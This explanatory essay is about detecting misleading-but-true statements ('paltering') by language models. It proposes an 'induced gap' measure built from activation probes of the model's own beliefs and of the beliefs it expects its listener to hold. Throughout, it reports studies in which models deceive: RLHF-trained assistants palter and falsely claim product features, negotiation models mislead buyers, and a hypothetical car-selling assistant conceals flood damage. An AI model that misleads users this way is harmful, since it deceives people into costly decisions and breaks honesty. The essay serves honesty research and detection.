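# Detecting misleading true statements by reading what a language model expects its listener to believe

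## Why an honesty check can miss a true statement that misleads

In research on language models, honesty concerns whether a model believes what it asserts. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for developing and governing AI that does not lie, calls a system honest if it makes only statements that it believes, and truthful if it makes only, or almost only, statements that are true. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is honest but untruthful, while one that knows the right date and gives another is dishonest. A test of factual accuracy marks both answers wrong without distinguishing between them, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) makes this criticism of most truthfulness tests. Researchers interested in honesty have therefore looked for ways to find out what a model believes as well as what it says.

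Both definitions leave out an old form of deception, in which a speaker says only things that are true, and that the speaker believes, but still leaves the listener with a false belief. Such statements are misleading truths, and the literature often calls the practice paltering. Language models do it too. One proposed remedy is to read from a model's internal activity both what it takes to be true and what it expects its listener to believe, then look for statements that widen the difference between the two. A working method, most of it simple, already exists for reading what the model takes to be true.

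### Reading a belief from activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector at every position in the text, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than replace it, information that an early layer adds stays readable many layers later unless something cancels it.

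Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. In the sentence "The car has a new battery, and it starts well", a head can carry information about the car to the position of "it". Other components work on one position at a time. All the numbers the network computes as it processes a text are its activations. They change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same once training ends.

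A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on these activations while leaving the model alone. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe the most studied form as logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. If x is the activation vector, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in x, w·x is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b so that p comes out near 1 for examples with one label and near 0 for examples with the other. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far x lies along it.

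A truth probe is trained and tested on plain sentences, some true ("The city of Paris is in France") and some false. The researcher runs the model over each sentence and records the activations at the final token, the first position where the model has processed the whole sentence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the average activation, drops the constant b, fits the weights over 1,000 training steps on 70% of the sentences, and tests on the other 30%. If the probe sorts the held-back sentences well, the activations at that layer carry information that separates true from false.

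That information may not amount to a belief, and the labels used to train the probe matter here. A probe trained on whether each sentence is actually true learns to predict truth, but an honesty check needs the model's opinion. Partly for this reason, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) has the model answer Yes or No to each statement and uses its answer as the label. The two kinds of label should mostly agree for simple facts that a model has learnt well.

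A probe may also have found a pattern that the model never uses. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tests for this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's activations and observing the output. It scales the direction so that adding it once shifts the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, then has the model label statements TRUE or FALSE. A score of 0 means the addition had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

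In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way a network trained only to predict text could come to track truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts the next words better if it can tell which kind of text it is reading. Their one-layer toy transformer first memorised individual facts, then, over a longer stretch of training, learned to separate true from false along a line. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. Nobody has shown that this is the only mechanism by which a truth direction could arise.

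### The simple honesty check

A probe of this kind makes honesty measurable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025)* states that if researchers can determine what a system assesses as true, they can define dishonesty as stating something "believed" to be false; otherwise, the concept has no operational definition.

The honesty check lists the propositions that the model's answer asserts and reads from the activations how strongly the model takes each one to be true. The answer passes if every reading agrees with the assertion. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) has the same structure but doesn't use activations. It puts the model under pressure to deceive in one prompt, elicits its belief with a neutral prompt, and compares the two replies.

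Suppose a seller's AI assistant knows that a used car has been through a flood but has never been in a collision. A buyer asks about the car's history, and the assistant says, "It has never been in a collision." The buyer concludes that the car is undamaged.

| Proposition | What the assistant takes it to be | What the answer asserts | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car has been in a collision | False | False | Match |
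| The car has been through a flood | True | Nothing | Nothing to compare |
| The car is undamaged | False | Nothing | Nothing to compare |

The check can only be applied to the first line, where the assistant's statement and its belief agree. On the second line the assistant has a belief but has made no statement. On the third line the buyer has come to believe something the assistant takes to be false, but the assistant never asserted it, so no rule about assertions applies. Even a perfect probe would not help, since the readings in the table are already correct. *The MASK Benchmark* follows a definition on which a lie must be something the speaker knows or believes to be false. Under that definition the assistant would not have lied, but the extended check does not need to settle whether this counts as a lie.

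### How often models do this

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured paltering before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that evaluators rate highly. Their main test used 1,200 scenarios in which a shopper compares three products but sees only the prices. The assistant, a small Llama model, has a table of eight features for each product, sometimes with gaps. A second model, o3-mini, read every answer and flagged paltering, which its instructions described as technically true statements that mislead by intentionally leaving out key context.

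After RLHF, paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping test, though it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. On a second set of 2,400 scenarios across 100 assistant roles, the rise was only 7.9%. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three cleaners had one, and before RLHF the model named both and pointed to the cheaper, at $302. After RLHF, it recommended the third, at $268, as the cheapest that "may" meet the requirement. The product table had no information about that cleaner's filter.

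Paltering was harmful as well as common. In a regression on the decisions evaluators made after talking to the assistant, paltering was associated with a drop in utility of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after. The drop after RLHF was the largest for any of the four kinds of misleading talk in the study, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims.

These numbers depend on judging which answers are paltering, and people do that inconsistently. When ten participants rated each of 30 answers for paltering, their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. The judge model matched the majority on 70% of the answers, including every answer where at least 80% of the raters agreed. Empty rhetoric also went up by 39.8% in the same test, so a judge that sometimes mistook sales talk for paltering would show a rise too. Paltering still appears to have increased, but the size of the increase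 is much less certain.

The same training also produced plain falsehoods. When the product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the larger of the two Llama models claimed the feature anyway in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. The simple check can catch these false claims as long as the model still believes the feature is absent, and Liang and colleagues found that training had degraded the model's beliefs less than its willingness to report them.

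Both Llama models are old by now, but newer work using different methods points to the same conclusion. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over groceries. A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is "misleading but technically true", and 2 is withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both parties' price limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. A mixture of lies and withheld information could also average 1. The paper reports that outright lies were rare, and if so, most scores must have been 1. However, in a trial that the paper presents as representative, the seller states a minimum price about a dollar above its real one, which is false.

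*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) more cleanly separates leaving facts out from presenting them differently. Twelve model configurations each summarised six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, once under neutral instructions and once for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. Even the most affected model left out only about one extra adverse fact per eleven summaries. But all 12 configurations moved favourable facts earlier and described the facts in language that suited the goal better.

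That result is some evidence against treating the car example as typical, since the assistant there omits the adverse fact. But a seller who answers questions one at a time has much more room to omit a fact than a model told to summarise six of them. *The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a used-car sale in which a seller model knows the defects and a buyer model asks about them. The seller's deception often takes the form of selective disclosure or evasive reassurance. It is still hard to say how often this happens in open conversation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) sorts a seller's answers into accurate, misleading and false, but its main measure combines the misleading and false answers.

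### What the check would have to read

Requiring the assistant to mention every relevant fact would make the simple check hard to apply, because someone would have to write down what the assistant should have said. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of 50 deception benchmarks, gives this as the reason omission is hard to test. All 50 benchmarks test fabrication. Deception probes often have the same limit, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading truths from what theirs are meant to detect. Requiring the assistant to mention everything would also rule out most good answers, since any useful reply leaves out nearly all of what the speaker knows.

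Another way to fix the check is to treat whatever the answer implies as if the assistant had asserted it. The check would then compare "the car is undamaged" with the assistant's belief, and the answer would fail. But what the answer implies depends on who is listening. A buyer who has already read the flood report would draw no false conclusion from the same answer and would only learn a fact about collisions. If the assistant wrongly believed the buyer had read the report, the buyer would still be misled, but because the assistant was mistaken about what the buyer knew.

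The extended check therefore needs two estimates for the same proposition, both taken from the model's activations. The own-belief readout estimates the model's credence in the proposition, meaning its degree of belief from 0 to 1. The listener-belief readout estimates the credence that the model expects its listener to have. For "the car is undamaged", an assistant that understands what it is doing should have a low own-belief readout and, after it answers, a high listener-belief readout.

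## The proposed check: comparing two beliefs before and after a statement

The check reads the listener's expected credence twice, once with the statement and once with something else in its place. Reading the two credences only once, after the assistant has answered, would show that the assistant and the buyer disagree about the car, but not that the answer contributed to the disagreement. The buyer may have thought the car was undamaged before asking.

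### The calculation

Call the proposition p, the statement u and the alternative u0. Write b_M(p) for the own-belief readout and b_L(p) for the listener-belief readout. The check has five steps:

1. Choose p, for example "the car is undamaged".
2. Choose u0, which might be silence or a fuller answer.
3. Read b_M(p) from the activations before the model answers.
4. Read b_L(p|u) from a run in which the conversation ends with u, and b_L(p|u0) from a run in which it ends with u0.
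5. Subtract the belief gap under u0 from the belief gap under u.

The result is the induced gap:

induced gap = |b_L(p|u) − b_M(p)| − |b_L(p|u0) − b_M(p)|

The value lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means the model expects u to leave the listener further from the model's own view than u0 would. Since b_M(p) is the same in both terms, the formula assumes that making the statement does not change the model's belief in p.

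In the car example, with invented numbers, the buyer considers three possibilities: the car is undamaged (0.60), it has been in a collision (0.25), or it has been through a flood (0.15). The assistant knows about the flood and gives "undamaged" a probability of 0.02, so the gap between their probabilities for "undamaged" is 0.58 before the assistant answers.

The assistant then says the car has never been in a collision. A buyer who takes this literally rules out a collision and keeps the other two possibilities in the same proportion, so "undamaged" rises to 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The gap is now 0.78. If the alternative is silence, and silence leaves the buyer at 0.60, the induced gap is 0.20.

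Most buyers would infer more from the answer, because they expect a seller to mention a flood. Suppose the buyer puts the chance of hearing this sentence at 0.9 if the car is undamaged, 0.1 if it has been through a flood and 0 if it has been in a collision. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance gives 0.54, 0.015 and 0. The buyer's new credence that the car is undamaged is 0.54 / 0.555, or about 0.97. The gap is 0.95 and the induced gap is 0.37.

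*Assertion and Belief* (2026) uses the same rule in a study of language models. It weights each state of the world by its prior probability and by the probability that the speaker would say the sentence in that state. If the second probability is zero, the state is ruled out, however high its prior.

The buyer's trust in the seller accounts for nearly half of the 0.37. The check therefore depends heavily on what kind of listener the model expects. If the model expected a literal-minded buyer, the induced gap for the same words would be much smaller.

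### Choosing the alternative

Now let u0 be the full answer "It has never been in a collision, but it has been through a flood." Suppose this would lower the buyer's belief to 0.02, the same as the assistant's. The gap under u0 is then zero, and the induced gap rises to 0.78 for the literal buyer and 0.95 for the trusting one, even though the assistant's actual answer and the buyer are the same as before. It rises because it now includes the error that the buyer already had and the assistant left uncorrected. When u0 was silence, it included only the error that the assistant's words added.

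*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) summarises a similar distinction drawn by the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan (1977). They separate deception by commission, where the speaker causes the listener's state of belief, from deception by omission, where the speaker allows it. In either case, the listener may gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true one, or continue without a true one. Running the check with both alternatives separates causing from allowing. Of the trusting buyer's final gap of 0.95, the assistant caused 0.37 and allowed 0.58 to persist.

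A speaker can also cause a false belief to persist, which a simple comparison of the listener's beliefs before and after the statement would miss. Suppose the buyer, still at 0.60, is about to open the flood report. The assistant truthfully remarks that the report is forty pages long, and the buyer puts it away. The buyer's credence stays at 0.60, but without the remark the buyer would have read the report and their credence would have dropped to 0.02, so the induced gap is 0.58. Chisholm and Feehan count this as commission because, "but for the act", the listener would have given up the false belief. The readout under u0 therefore has to reflect both what the buyer believes now and what the model expects to happen next. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) puts Chisholm and Feehan's categories into formal logic and also treats deception as a form of reasoning about causes.

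Silence can carry information. If the buyer has asked a direct question, a seller who does not answer seems to be hiding something. Suppose sellers dodge the question 5% of the time when the car is undamaged and half the time when it is damaged. A dodge would then lower the buyer's belief that the car is undamaged from 0.60 to 0.13, and the misleading answer would have an induced gap of 0.84 compared with a dodge. Anyone using silence as the alternative therefore has to specify whether nobody asked or nobody answered. In some settings, silence amounts to a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Californian perjury case in which the court treated a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand in response to questions as answering no. Fallis argues more generally in *Lying and omissions* that not speaking may be lying when listeners can interpret it as a communication.

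The formula also counts some changes that not everyone would call deception. If the credence of a buyer who knew about the flood rose from 0.02 to 0.40, the induced gap would be 0.38, slightly more than in the main example, though this buyer would still think the car is probably damaged. The philosopher James Mahon argues that keeping someone ignorant is not deceiving them, since they have no false belief. Anyone who agrees could require that the listener's credence end above one half while the model's is below it.

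### Choosing the proposition

The same answer gives different results for different propositions. In the table, the assistant's credences are 0.02 for "undamaged", 0 for "collision" and 0.98 for "flood". The alternative is a silence that does not change the buyer's beliefs.

| Proposition | Buyer before | Literal buyer after | Induced gap | Trusting buyer after | Induced gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
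| The car is undamaged | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.97 | +0.37 |
| The car has been in a collision | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| The car has been through a flood | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.03 | +0.12 |

The check correctly shows the answer as helpful on the collision proposition, since the buyer has learnt something true. More surprisingly, the induced gap on the flood proposition is negative for a literal buyer, even though the flood is the fact that the assistant left out. This happens because ruling out a collision makes everything else more likely, including a flood. Checking the flood proposition therefore does not solve the problem, and neither does adding up all three rows, since the literal buyer's total is −0.10.

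The proposition that matters is the one the buyer will act on, and someone has to identify it. When the listener asks a specific question, the proposition is often clear from the question. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes misleading truths given in reply to a question from unprompted ones, and notes that a used-car buyer may or may not ask about past accidents. For unprompted statements in car sales, someone who knows the trade could list the important topics in advance, such as damage, mileage and previous owners. Nobody could write such a list for open conversation, because nobody knows beforehand what will come up.

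Another language model could read each answer and write down what a typical listener would conclude. It would miss conclusions that depend on something peculiar to this listener, such as a buyer's belief that dealers never sell flooded cars. The speaking model may have information about that belief, but if it were asked to name the propositions to check, a deceptive model could name harmless ones. A very long list would avoid some of these omissions, but each added proposition could cause another false alarm.

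### Separating the gap, its cause and the intention

The check can support three findings, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that a gap exists, which is shown by a difference between the two readouts, as there was before the assistant said anything. The second is that the statement caused all or part of the gap, which is shown by a positive induced gap when the statement is compared with a suitable alternative. The third is that the speaker intended the gap, which neither of these results establishes on its own.

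Because the check uses the beliefs that the model expects its listener to have, it avoids flagging some cases where a speaker misleads someone by accident. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi did not expect her words to cause this false belief, so a readout of her expectations would show no increase in the gap.

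A speaker can also foresee a false belief without intending it. Suppose the assistant has to fill in a form whose only question about damage is "Any collisions?", with boxes for yes and no. It ticks "no" and expects the buyer to infer more than the answer supports. The induced gap is 0.37, the same as for an assistant that chose its words to hide the flood.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception. Chisholm and Feehan allow unintentional deception, while many others reserve the word for intentional acts and use "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2020) argues that even intentionally causing a false belief can be manipulation rather than deception if the speaker has not convinced the listener of anything. A positive induced gap is therefore evidence of misleading in the broad sense, whether or not it was intentional. Showing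 intention would also require evidence that the model chose those words because it expected them to cause the false belief.

### Some harder cases

A listener may already be mistaken. Rogers and colleagues describe a recruiter whose only suitable candidate, Claire, remarks that there must be many other qualified people. If the recruiter stays silent, Claire keeps her false belief, and the induced gap is zero if the baseline is silence but large if the baseline is a correction. If the recruiter truthfully replies that more than 100 people applied, Claire may become more confident in her false belief. But if she already gave it a probability of 0.95, the gap can grow by at most 0.05, and a check that ignores small increases would miss the change. Odds show the change more clearly, because a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 moves them from 19:1 to 99:1, which could make Claire much harder to persuade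 otherwise.

Always using the full answer as the alternative would make the check flag an assistant for keeping a confidence. Suppose a car's owner has told the assistant privately that she is selling because she is ill. When the buyer asks why she is selling, the assistant says that it cannot discuss her reasons. The induced gap is large if the alternative is a full answer, but about zero if it is silence. *The morality of deception* argues for "a large and principled break" between misleading someone and merely not revealing what one knows, and using silence as the alternative respects that break. If the assistant instead says that the owner is moving nearer to her sister, which is true but is not why she is selling, the gap widens even against silence. The assistant may have had a good motive, but it still misled the buyer, and the calculation cannot settle whether it should have done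 so.

Fiction should pass the check. A model that writes a ghost story about a house empty since 1911 does not expect its reader to believe the house exists, so b_L does not change. This only works if the listener-belief readout tracks what the reader believes about the real world rather than what the reader accepts within the story. A novelist who claims that an invented story is a disguised account of real events does expect readers to believe it, and the check should flag that case.

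Honest teaching can produce as large an induced gap as deception. A teacher who tells a class that water boils at 100 °C may expect pupils to conclude that it does so everywhere. If the pupils' belief in that proposition rises from 0.50 to 0.90 while the teacher's is 0.01, the induced gap is 0.40, slightly larger than the car seller's. The teacher caused the error and foresaw it, yet few people would call this deception. The teacher was trying to convey that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and on that proposition the gap shrinks. The teacher would also give the full story to any pupil who asked about mountains. Asking a follow-up question is an easy extra test for a model, since an assistant that admits the flood when asked directly is easier to excuse than one that keeps dodging.

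### Belief misalignment, a related measure

A related measure compares the listener's beliefs with the facts instead of with the speaker's beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call it belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (1/n) × (Σ|φ_i − b_i(n)| − Σ|φ_i − b_i(0)|)

Here φ_i is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, b_i(0) is the listener's credence in that fact before the speaker's first utterance, and b_i(n) is the credence after the final (nth) utterance. The sums run over all the facts at stake. In one of the paper's examples, a house buyer starts out wrong about two of five facts, talks to an honest seller, and ends up right about all five. With three updates, the score is (0 − 2) / 3, or −0.67.

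The experiments used conversations between pairs of language models in four settings: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two agents dividing up items. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs throughout each conversation. Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues for deception. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.67 for a count of utterances that a judge model labelled deceptive and 0.61 for a count of false ones. A measure that adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it, reached 0.74. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

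Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the average of 0.41 across eight models with no instruction to deceive is not a rate of deception. Raw scores in the house task ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a buyer whose accuracy did not change would score about 0.67, and the task's average of 0.42 would mean that buyers typically ended up closer to the truth than they began. The paper's headline figure, deception in about 26% of turns, matches the average for a different measure, the judge model's count of deceptive utterances.

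Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to lower its belief misalignment in the house task. It scored 0.11, against 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. They report this as a 77.6% reduction, but that percentage also depends on where the rescaled zero happens to fall. The drop is still large, and it suggests that a score based on the listener's beliefs can work as a training target. The trained model also did worse at its task, with a reward of 0.40 against 0.53.

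It is less clear how well belief misalignment handles misleading truths. The paper illustrates omission with a charity worker who never mentions that the charity lacks a full team and has not yet helped 100 children. Belief misalignment is 0.25, while the count of deceptive utterances is 0. But according to the beliefs printed with the example, the donor was already wrong about both facts at the start, so neither contributed to the score. It rose because the donor came to believe that the charity was new and had high overheads, and stopped believing in a planned kitchen that the worker had talked about throughout. Those changes look more like errors in estimating the donor's beliefs than effects of the omission. The car answer misleads because one fact suggests another, as when a buyer hears about many bathrooms and infers many bedrooms. The paper deliberately leaves out such cases because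 human raters would find them hard to judge.

Honest mistakes score differently when the listener's belief is compared with the speaker's belief instead of the facts. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes, with a credence of 0.98, that the car is undamaged, and says so. The buyer's credence rises from 0.60 to 0.97. On that one proposition, belief misalignment is +0.37, but the induced gap is −0.37 because the buyer's belief has moved closer to the assistant's. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* explains that a hearer finds deception and honest mistakes hard to tell apart because in both cases the speaker's report conflicts with what the hearer takes to be true.

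The reverse also happens. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes his comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. Belief misalignment falls because the guards end up with a true belief, but the induced gap is positive because the prisoner expected them to believe something false.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their score would be too low for a sceptical listener and too high for one who reads too much into small cues. The induced gap uses the listener that the speaker imagines, so it does not vary with how the real listener reacts. This suits an honesty check but makes the gap a poor measure of harm. If an assistant wrongly thinks the buyer has read the flood report, the gap would be about zero.

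The main advantage of the induced gap is that a developer could compute it without knowing the facts or questioning the buyer, even during a conversation in which only the assistant knows about the flood. This requires reading b_L from the model's activations, which is harder than reading what the model itself takes to be true.

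## Decoding what a story character believes

Most of the evidence that a model's activations carry someone else's belief comes from stories in which a character misses an event, which psychologists call false-belief tasks. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe the classic example in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Sally puts a sandwich on a table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. Anyone who keeps track of what Sally missed will expect her to look for the sandwich on the table.

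*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories of this kind to test whether linear probes could read from a model both what is true in the story and what its main character believes.

### The oat-milk story

The stories come from BigToM, a dataset made by having GPT-4 fill in 200 templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version and misses it in the false-belief version.

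Zhu and colleagues ended each story with one of two statements, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. They ran the model on the whole text without asking it a question, and recorded the activations of every attention head at the last token. Each text has a protagonist label for whether Noor would think the statement is true, and an oracle label for whether an all-knowing reader would.

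| Version | Statement | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | Oat milk | False | False |
| Noor misses the swap | Almond milk | True | False |
| Noor misses the swap | Oat milk | False | True |

Each statement's oracle label is the same in both versions, so a probe can predict it without any information about what Noor saw. The protagonist label is harder to predict because it depends on both the statement and what Noor saw. "Almond milk" is true for Noor in one version and false in the other, and each version has one true statement and one false one.

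This matters because a linear probe only adds up weighted evidence. If the activations held "the statement matches the facts" and "Noor saw the swap" as two separate pieces, no weighted sum of them could classify more than three of the four rows correctly, or 75%. A linear probe can do better only if the model has already combined the two pieces.

### What the probes found

The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe on each attention head for each label. Many heads predicted the oracle label well, and the best averaged 97.8%. For the protagonist label, most heads did no better than guessing, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% on the validation set. Picking the best of many heads on a single split of the data probably inflated that figure. Over 100 random splits, the best head averaged 78.3%, and the ten best were all in the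 same layer.

The average of 78.3% is only slightly above 75%, although all ten heads passed a statistical test against that threshold. The pattern of errors is better evidence that the model combines the two pieces of information. A probe that got exactly three rows right would score 100% on one version of the stories and 50% on the other. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief ones, so it seems to carry some information about what the character believes, although it is wrong more than one time in five.

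Zhu and colleagues also trained a joint probe to predict both labels at once. It has four classes, one for each row of the table, and gives class k the probability

p_k = e^(w_k·x + b_k) / Σ_j e^(w_j·x + b_j)

where x is the head's activations and each class has its own weights. The best head reached 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. They take this as a sign that some heads encode how the two beliefs relate, for example whether Noor and the oracle agree.

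The joint result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe can pick the right row from whether the statement matches the facts and whether Noor saw the swap, even if the model has not combined the two. Two results suggest that this is what happened. Knowing the row also gives the protagonist label, so the best joint head yields that label at least 79.0% of the time. But when heads were probed for the protagonist label alone, that head was not among the ten best, the last of which averaged 76.5%. Probes with a hidden layer, which can combine the two facts themselves, were also more accurate overall.

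Where the combining happens matters even to a developer who only wants the right answer. A joint probe that relies on a sentence like "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk" has little information to use in a conversation. The car buyer's messages, for example, don't include which reports the buyer has missed.

These experiments also don't show that a probe can measure degrees of belief, which the check subtracts to get the induced gap. Characters in BigToM are either right or wrong, so every training label is 0 or 1. A probe output of 0.7 therefore reflects uncertainty about whether the character believes the statement, rather than a prediction that the character is 70% confident in it.

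### Steering along the same directions

Zhu and colleagues used steering to test whether the model uses this information. They took the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations along a probe's direction while the model answered two-choice questions about what characters believe. The table gives the share of correct answers for Mistral and for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. "Both" is the share of scenarios where the model answered both the true-belief and the false-belief versions correctly.

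| Direction | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Towards the protagonist's belief | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Away from the oracle's belief | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
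| Joint: true for the protagonist, false for the oracle | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered as if the character knew what had happened. Steering along the joint direction doubled its accuracy on false-belief stories, but accuracy on true-belief stories fell by 0.10, partly because more of the answers were unusable. The share of scenarios with both answers right still rose from 0.31 to 0.58, which would not have happened if the model had merely started to prefer the outdated answer.

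DeepSeek looks much more like a model with a changed preference. Its accuracy on false-belief stories rose by 0.27, but its score for getting both versions right only went from 0.37 to 0.38, which is lower than with a random direction. After steering, it got exactly one version right in 61% of scenarios, up from 46%, as happens when a model gives the same answer whether or not the character saw the change. With about 100 scenarios, the small differences between directions mean little, but there is no sign that the joint direction helped DeepSeek tell the two versions apart.

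The protagonist direction made almost no difference to either model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle's signal masked its effect. Alternatively, the direction may predict what the character believes without the model using it to answer. Either explanation is a problem for the proposed check, because a listener-belief readout would most naturally be a probe of this kind. If a model plans its words using some other representation of the listener, the readout could be accurate in testing and still miss the belief that shaped the answer.

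The joint direction partly carried over to other tasks. BigToM also has questions about what a character will do next (forward action) and about what a character must believe, given what they did (backward belief). With the direction from the original task, Mistral's score on both versions rose from 0.26 to 0.33 on forward action and from 0.16 to 0.22 on backward belief. DeepSeek's rose from 0.31 to 0.37 on forward action but fell from 0.29 to 0.28 on backward belief.

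Mistral also improved on ToMi, an older set of stories about people moving objects between containers. Its accuracy on the false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. Zhu and colleagues found that the words that most affected the joint direction described what the character wanted and did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. This is good evidence that the direction has something to do with belief, though a probe that read these words separately would also depend on them.

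### Model size, training and wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used the same BigToM task but probed the residual stream instead of individual attention heads.

Protagonist probes were more accurate on larger models. They reached about 80% for Llama-2-13B but only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text. Chat training also raised the accuracy of the best Llama-2 probe, by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion, where accuracy was roughly 90%. If the trend with size continues, current models should be easier to read than Mistral-7B was, but the trend is based on only three sizes of one model family.

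A probe on the residual stream has thousands of weights, but BigToM's 200 templates supply at most 800 combinations of version and statement for this task, so the probe could memorise its training examples. In the early layers, protagonist probes scored below 50% on new examples, which Bortoletto and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The scores may fall below chance because the two versions of a story are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, a probe that memorised the first would get the second wrong. Bortoletto and colleagues note that Zhu and colleagues had replaced such scores with 50%.

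They added two controls. First, they trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes performed at chance. For Pythia, protagonist accuracy was too low for this comparison to be very informative. Second, they compressed the activations to their main directions of variation, called principal components, before training. A few components usually preserved most of the accuracy, so the probes did not need thousands of weights to succeed.

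Neither control rules out a probe relying on superficial wording. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with everything in the text, including any giveaway words, so even a probe that relied entirely on those words would drop to chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes models for other kinds of social judgement, includes a more direct control, a classifier whose only input is which words the text contains. Its probes beat this classifier in most layers of three models.

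Such a classifier can do surprisingly well. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes for the capabilities a user's request calls for. A classifier based on word counts got 83% of the ordinary test cases right, compared with 94% for the probe on Llama 3.1 8B. On requests with misleading wording, the classifier's accuracy fell to 39% and the probe's to 60%.

Unlike the oracle label, the protagonist label is partly protected against this problem, because every statement is true for the character in one version of the story and false in the other. A classifier that adds up evidence from individual words therefore cannot predict the protagonist label well.

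Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompts in four ways:

- **Random:** ten random tokens before the statement.
- **Misleading:** a second statement, taken from an unrelated story.
- **Time specification:** a note that the statement refers to the end of the story.
- **Initial belief:** a sentence giving the character's belief before the change, such as that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

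Stating the initial belief made protagonist probes more accurate. The other three changes generally made them less accurate, and the misleading statement did so in every model. Oracle probes' accuracy stayed at about 95% or higher throughout.

These results are a problem for the check because real conversations contain far more irrelevant text than ten tokens or one stray sentence. Bortoletto and colleagues expected the time note to help, since "the pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the start of the story and false at the end. Its failure is also worrying, because the check has to read what a listener believes before and after a statement. A readout that doesn't distinguish the two moments would give the wrong induced gap even if it generally tracked the listener's beliefs well.

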